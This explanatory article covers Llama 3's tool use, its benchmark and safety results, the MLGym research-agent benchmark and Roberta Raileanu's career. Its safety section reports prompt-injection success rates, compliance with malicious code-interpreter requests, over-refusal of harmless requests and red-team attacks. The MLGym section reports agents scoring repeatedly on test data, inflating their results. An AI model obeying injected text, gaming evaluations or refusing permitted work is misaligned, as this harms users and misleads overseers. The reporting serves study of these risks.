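High scores on BFCL did not require Meta's training method or a very large model. Groq, an AI chip company, fine-tuned the April Llama 3 models for tool use and reported 90.8% for the 70B version and 89.1% for the 8B version, both higher than the score of Meta's 405B model. Willison covered the release in *Llama 3 Groq Tool Use Models* on 17 July 2024, six days before Meta released its July models. The scores he lists for Claude and GPT-4 match those in Meta's table almost exactly, so the two companies probably used similar versions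 of the test. However, Groq trained its models specifically for tool use, while Meta needed its models to remain good at other tasks too.

Meta warns developers that the 8B model cannot reliably hold a conversation while tool definitions are in its prompt, and advises removing them for normal chat. The model's BFCL score of 76.1% measures how accurately it writes tool calls and does not cover this problem.

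*Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (2026) tested models on more realistic conversations. The later Llama 3.3 70B completed 14.1% of tasks, compared with 54.9% for GPT-4o, and nearly all of Llama's successes were in the "chat" category. Two much smaller Llama models scored slightly higher than the 70B model, which suggests that some of the failures were due more to the format of the calls than to a lack of ability.

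### The human comparison with GPT-4o

The four benchmarks cover new tools, not the core tools Meta had trained Llama 3 to use. To test how well Llama 3 used the Python interpreter, the team collected 2,000 prompts that involved running code, drawing plots or working with uploaded files, and had people compare the 405B model's responses with GPT-4o's. Llama did significantly better at running code and drawing plots, but worse with uploaded files, even though it had been trained on 12 file types.

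GPT-4o ran through OpenAI's Assistants API, a developer service with its own tools, so the comparison was partly between the two companies' software and not just their models. Some of the prompts came from human annotators. Others were synthetic, as was much of Llama 3's training data, and this similarity could have given Llama an advantage. Meta reports no similar comparison for Brave Search or Wolfram Alpha.

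### Safety tests

A model that can run code can do more damage than one that only writes text. When the Llama team tested requests to misuse the code interpreter, the 405B model complied with 10.4% of the malicious prompts, while the less capable 70B model complied with 3.8%. The harm such code could do depends on how well a developer isolates the interpreter from the rest of the system.

Tools also expose a model to prompt injection, which is text meant to override the model's instructions. A model with a search engine may read such text on a web page. Such attacks succeeded against the 405B model 21.7% of the time. On average, Llama 3 was more vulnerable than GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Pro but less so than the Mixtral models. The benchmark was general and text-based, so it gives only a rough idea of how Llama 3 would respond to a hostile search result.

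The team's dedicated safety benchmark for tool use covered only search. The 405B model broke Meta's safety rules significantly less often than the one competitor tested, which was not named, but refused slightly more harmless requests. Outsiders cannot reproduce the result because the benchmark is internal. Meta's red team, which tried to make the model misbehave, also found several attacks specific to tool use, some of which worked on many early versions. The Llama team used such findings to improve its safety training and tests.

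Meta released safety filters for developers to run alongside the model. One, Llama Guard 3, caught 88% of unsafe tool-use content but also flagged 17.6% of safe tool-use content, compared with 4.0% of safe ordinary English text. Another, Prompt Guard, caught 71.4% of the prompt injections hidden in outside material and wrongly flagged 1.0% of harmless text.

The team also tested whether Llama 3 with its tools would help people plan a chemical or biological attack. Pairs of participants spent six hours writing fictitious plans. Some pairs had only the internet, while others also had Llama 3 with web search, Python and Wolfram Alpha. Experts who scored the plans found no significant advantage for the pairs with Llama 3, and Meta concluded that releasing the models carried a low risk of making such attacks more likely.

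## From tool use to AI research agents, 2024 to 2026

After the tool-use work, Raileanu led a team at Meta that developed agents for machine-learning research. In February 2025 the team published MLGym, a test environment in which the largest Llama 3 model beat most of the starting solutions but trailed three of the four other models tested. Raileanu left Meta that May and now works at DeepMind on systems that make discoveries on their own. Meta has since built a new family of models around agents.

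### The AI Scientist team

Raileanu calls the group the "AI Engineer and AI Scientist team" on her homepage. It was probably the same as the "Llama Research Agents Team" named in her last CV from Meta. The group aimed to speed up AI research with agents that form hypotheses, write code, train models, run experiments and use the results to decide what to try next. The homepage gives no start date, but the work had probably begun by 2024, when Deepak Nathani interned under Raileanu on "advancing AI research with AI".

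A research agent calls tools much as Llama 3 does, but it may make dozens of calls in one task, each depending on the ones before. Air Street Press warns in its profile of Raileanu that an agent may call a tool "badly, repeatedly, and confidently". An agent that trains an image classifier might introduce a bug at step 10, see an error message at step 12 and have to work out which edit caused it. It can also find a good solution and then lose it by making further changes.

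### How MLGym works

*MLGym* (Nathani, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a software environment for research agents and a benchmark of 13 tasks. The environment uses the Gym interface, a standard in reinforcement learning in which a program sends an action and gets back an observation, so other researchers can train agents in it as well as test them.

In MLGym, an agent acts by writing shell commands. It starts with a description of the task and usually a baseline, which is working but mediocre code. The environment runs each command in an isolated container and returns the output before the agent writes the next one. In the paper's experiments, each agent had 50 steps and saw only its five most recent commands and their outputs.

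Besides ordinary shell commands, the agent has tools for:

- searching, viewing and editing files
- validating a solution, which returns its score and lets the agent continue
- submitting a solution, which ends the run
- finding research papers and reading them
- saving notes on past experiments and retrieving them later

In their experiments, Nathani and colleagues did not give the agents the tools for looking up papers or keeping a research log.

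The agent cannot alter the scoring script. If it tries, the editing tool returns a message about the missing permission, so the agent can correct itself. Time limits on training also stop the agent from simply making a model bigger.

The validation tool scores solutions on the test data, and agents can use it any number of times. Researchers normally hold back test data until the end, because picking the version that scores best on it inflates the result. The agents used the tool 1,066 times in total, so their scores are probably somewhat too high.

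### The tasks and the scoring

Six of the 13 tasks involve training a model on data, for example to predict house prices, caption images or predict text. Three use reinforcement learning to cross a maze, drive a car up a hill and play the arcade game Breakout. Another task has the agent speed up a program that solves 3-SAT, a classic logic problem.

In the other three tasks, the agent writes a strategy for a repeated game. One is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or betray the other. The strategy plays 20 rounds against a fixed program whose code the agent can read first, so the task mostly tests whether an agent can understand code and exploit it.

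Accuracy, game rewards and seconds can't simply be averaged, so Nathani and colleagues compared each model with the best one on each task. The ratio r is the best model's score divided by the model's own score, or the inverse if lower scores are better, so the best model gets r = 1. A model that fails to beat the baseline gets a ratio 5% worse than the baseline's.

For each model m, they then calculated a performance profile:

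ρₘ(τ) = the share of tasks on which log₁₀ r ≤ τ

The final score, AUP, is the area under this curve up to τₘₐₓ, the point where every model's curve has reached 1. The paper gives 1 as the lower limit of the area, but its published scores fit a lower limit of 0. With that limit, the formula reduces to:

AUPₘ = τₘₐₓ − (the average of log₁₀ r over all 13 tasks)

A model therefore loses points according to how many times worse than the best model it is.

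### Llama 3 against the other models

Nathani and colleagues ran five models four times on each task. The table shows each model's AUP, based on its best result at any point on each task, and the number of tasks on which that result beat the baseline.

| Model | AUP | Tasks above baseline |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | 1.150 | 12 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.142 | 12 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.140 | 12 |
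| Llama 3 405B | 1.015 | 11 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 9 |

On average, o1-preview's results were about 1.4 times as good as Llama's. Much of this gap comes from one task, the game Colonel Blotto, in which players divide troops among battlefields. Llama's strategy earned an average reward of 0.043, against 0.576 for Claude's. This 13-fold difference accounts for nearly half of all the points Llama lost, but a ratio between rewards means little in this game because rewards can be zero or negative. Without Blotto, the average gap to o1-preview shrinks to a factor of about 1.2, although Llama still comes fourth.

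The individual results give a better idea of what Llama could do:

| Task and measure | Baseline | Llama 3 405B | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images, accuracy | 0.497 | 0.548 | 0.895 (Claude) |
| Sentence inference, accuracy | 0.525 | 0.777 | 0.838 (Gemini) |
| Image captions, BLEU score | 0.279 | 0.294 | 0.298 (Claude) |
| Predicting text, loss (lower is better) | 4.673 | no valid result | 3.966 (o1-preview) |
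| Hill-climbing car, reward | 33.8 | 18.7 | 96.3 (o1-preview) |
| 3-SAT, seconds (lower is better) | 16.2 | 13.8 | 13.7 (o1-preview) |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, reward | 2.372 | 2.632 | 2.632 (Llama) |

Llama was close to the best on several tasks, but it barely improved the CIFAR-10 classifier and was the only model that never produced a valid solution to the text-prediction task. Its lead in the Prisoner's Dilemma is tiny and could be luck, because the opponent plays partly at random.

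Models sometimes failed to submit their best solutions. On image captioning, Claude reached 0.298, but its best final submission scored only 0.125. Llama submitted its best solution, which scored 0.294, and so ranked first on final submissions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Llama's best final submission scored the lowest of the five models.

Some failures were more basic, such as missing or wrongly formatted submissions, which caused about three quarters of the errors that ended runs. Nearly half of the agents' roughly 7,750 actions were file edits, and only 11 were file searches. Some agents submitted as early as step 5, probably before they had found a good solution.

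### Tuning known methods or finding new ones

Nathani and colleagues concluded that the models could improve on baselines, "usually by finding better hyperparameters", but did not come up with new hypotheses, algorithms or architectures. Hyperparameters are settings that a researcher chooses before training, such as how quickly a model learns.

The MLGym paper divides research ability into six levels, from reproducing published work (level 0) to pursuing a long-term research agenda (level 5). Its tasks target level 1, improving on a baseline that is not the state of the art, while a new method worth publishing at a top conference is level 3. The agents had 50 steps, a memory of five steps and no paper search, so they had little chance to go beyond level 1 and develop new ideas. The results are good evidence of how these models behaved in this setup, but weaker evidence of what they could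 have invented in a better one.

However, another benchmark from the period, *MLRC-Bench*, supports the same conclusion. It used seven research competitions that called for new methods, and the best agent closed only 9.3% of the gap between the baseline and the top human participants. It also found that a language model's ratings of how innovative an idea was did not match how well the idea worked.

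Researchers have since used MLGym in work on training agents, as its designers had hoped. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) trained research agents in automatically generated environments and tested them on all 13 MLGym tasks. *Compiled Agency* (2026) cites MLGym as a 2025 Conference on Language Modeling paper.

Raileanu's role in MLGym is easier to establish than her role in Llama 3's tool use. She is listed last of the paper's 17 authors, is one of its two contacts and, according to the CV, mentored its first author. Air Street Press describes MLGym as the product of an "AI Scientist" effort that she led.

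### What research agents do now

The models in MLGym date from 2024, and agents have improved a great deal since. In November 2026, OpenAI published *Research acceleration*, a report on how its own researchers use coding agents. According to EconoTimes, in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October agents completed without human help 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%.

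Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI still regards humans as central to AI development.

These figures aren't directly comparable with MLGym's, because OpenAI measured whether agents finished the work its researchers gave them, while MLGym measured how much agents improved a solution. Completing an assigned task may not require a new idea either, so the higher success rates don't show whether agents have moved beyond tuning.

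Nathani and colleagues had warned that agents able to improve their own training code might advance faster than people could understand or control the results. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that by September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was calling for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

### Tool use at Meta after Raileanu

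Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, a month before Raileanu left, and her CV lists no role on it. Work that Meta began after May 2025 is not hers, even where it deals with the same problems.

Some of Raileanu's former collaborators continued to work on agents. In September 2025, Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's new AI division, published *ARE*, a paper on simulated environments for agents. Its contributors include Dheeraj Mekala, first author of ToolVerifier. Grégoire Mialon and Thomas Scialom are two of its three contacts. Raileanu does not list the paper on her CV.

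In ARE, time passes and messages arrive while the model works out its next call, whereas many earlier tests paused the environment. In the paper's example, a user wants the agent to pass the family's streaming password from mother to father. The agent has asked the mother in a chat app and is looking there for a reply when she emails the password. It has to notice the email, stop searching the chat and forward the password.

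Gaia2, the benchmark built on ARE, has 1,120 such scenarios on a simulated phone with 101 tools. It scores an agent by comparing only the actions that change something, such as sending a message, with a human-annotated solution, so the agent can look things up in any order without losing marks. According to *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026), Gaia2 also includes deliberate tool failures, such as timeouts, and conflicting instructions that should prompt the agent to ask the user.

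No model was best at everything in the original tests. Stronger reasoning often made agents slower or more expensive, and spending more eventually stopped improving results. Llama 3.3 70B generated the contents of the simulated phones, and *Gaia2* (2026) charts how Llama 4 Maverick used the 12 phone apps as an agent.

Meta's newest models belong to a different family, Muse. *Introducing Muse Spark* (April 2026) lists tool use and the coordination of several agents among the first model's features. *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* (July 2026) claims "major gains in tool and computer use", and *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) reports further improvements on agent tasks.

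*Muse Wonder* (October 2026) introduced what Meta calls its most capable models. Meta says they keep pursuing a goal by trying other approaches when blocked, and check with the user before important actions. MLGym's agents often lacked these skills. Meta also compared the models' performance on the kinds of tasks it had trained for with their performance on unfamiliar ones. Muse Wonder Full did better on the unfamiliar tasks than the trend for Muse Spark 1.3 predicted, which Meta attributes to a larger and stronger base model. For Llama 3, Meta had prepared special training data to help the model use new tools. If Meta's explanation is right, some of that ability now comes from the base model instead.

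Three days later, Meta let anyone download a version of its earlier model, Muse Spark, as it had done with Llama. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes the model fixing bugs and adding features in a real iPhone app, and editing video in a professional editing program. Meta chose these demonstrations, so they show what the model can do but not how often it succeeds.

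These models may use little of the Llama 3 tool-use work. Meta says it began a "ground-up overhaul" of its AI work 14 months before Muse Wonder, or about August 2025, and that this involved rebuilding its systems from first principles.

### Raileanu at DeepMind, and reliable agents

Air Street Press reports that Raileanu leads DeepMind's Open-Endedness team and is building a group called Open-Ended Discovery. The group aims to have AI find new knowledge, capabilities or algorithms in a self-improving loop. MLGym's agents did not manage to make such discoveries. Raileanu's current CV lists scientific discovery, self-improvement and agents among her interests, but no longer tool use.

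Her clearest public statement on reliability is on her homepage, where she says she cares deeply that AI systems be "reliable, trustworthy, and aligned with human intentions". She doesn't explain there how to achieve this or how reliable an agent should be before people depend on it.

In May 2025, the month she changed jobs, Raileanu spoke or sat on a panel at a summit in Oxford on evaluating the reliability of agents, organized by the industry group MLCommons. Her CV lists the event but not the title or content of her contribution. She was also last author of Rainbow Teaming, a 2024 paper on automatically generating varied adversarial prompts, inputs designed to make a model misbehave.
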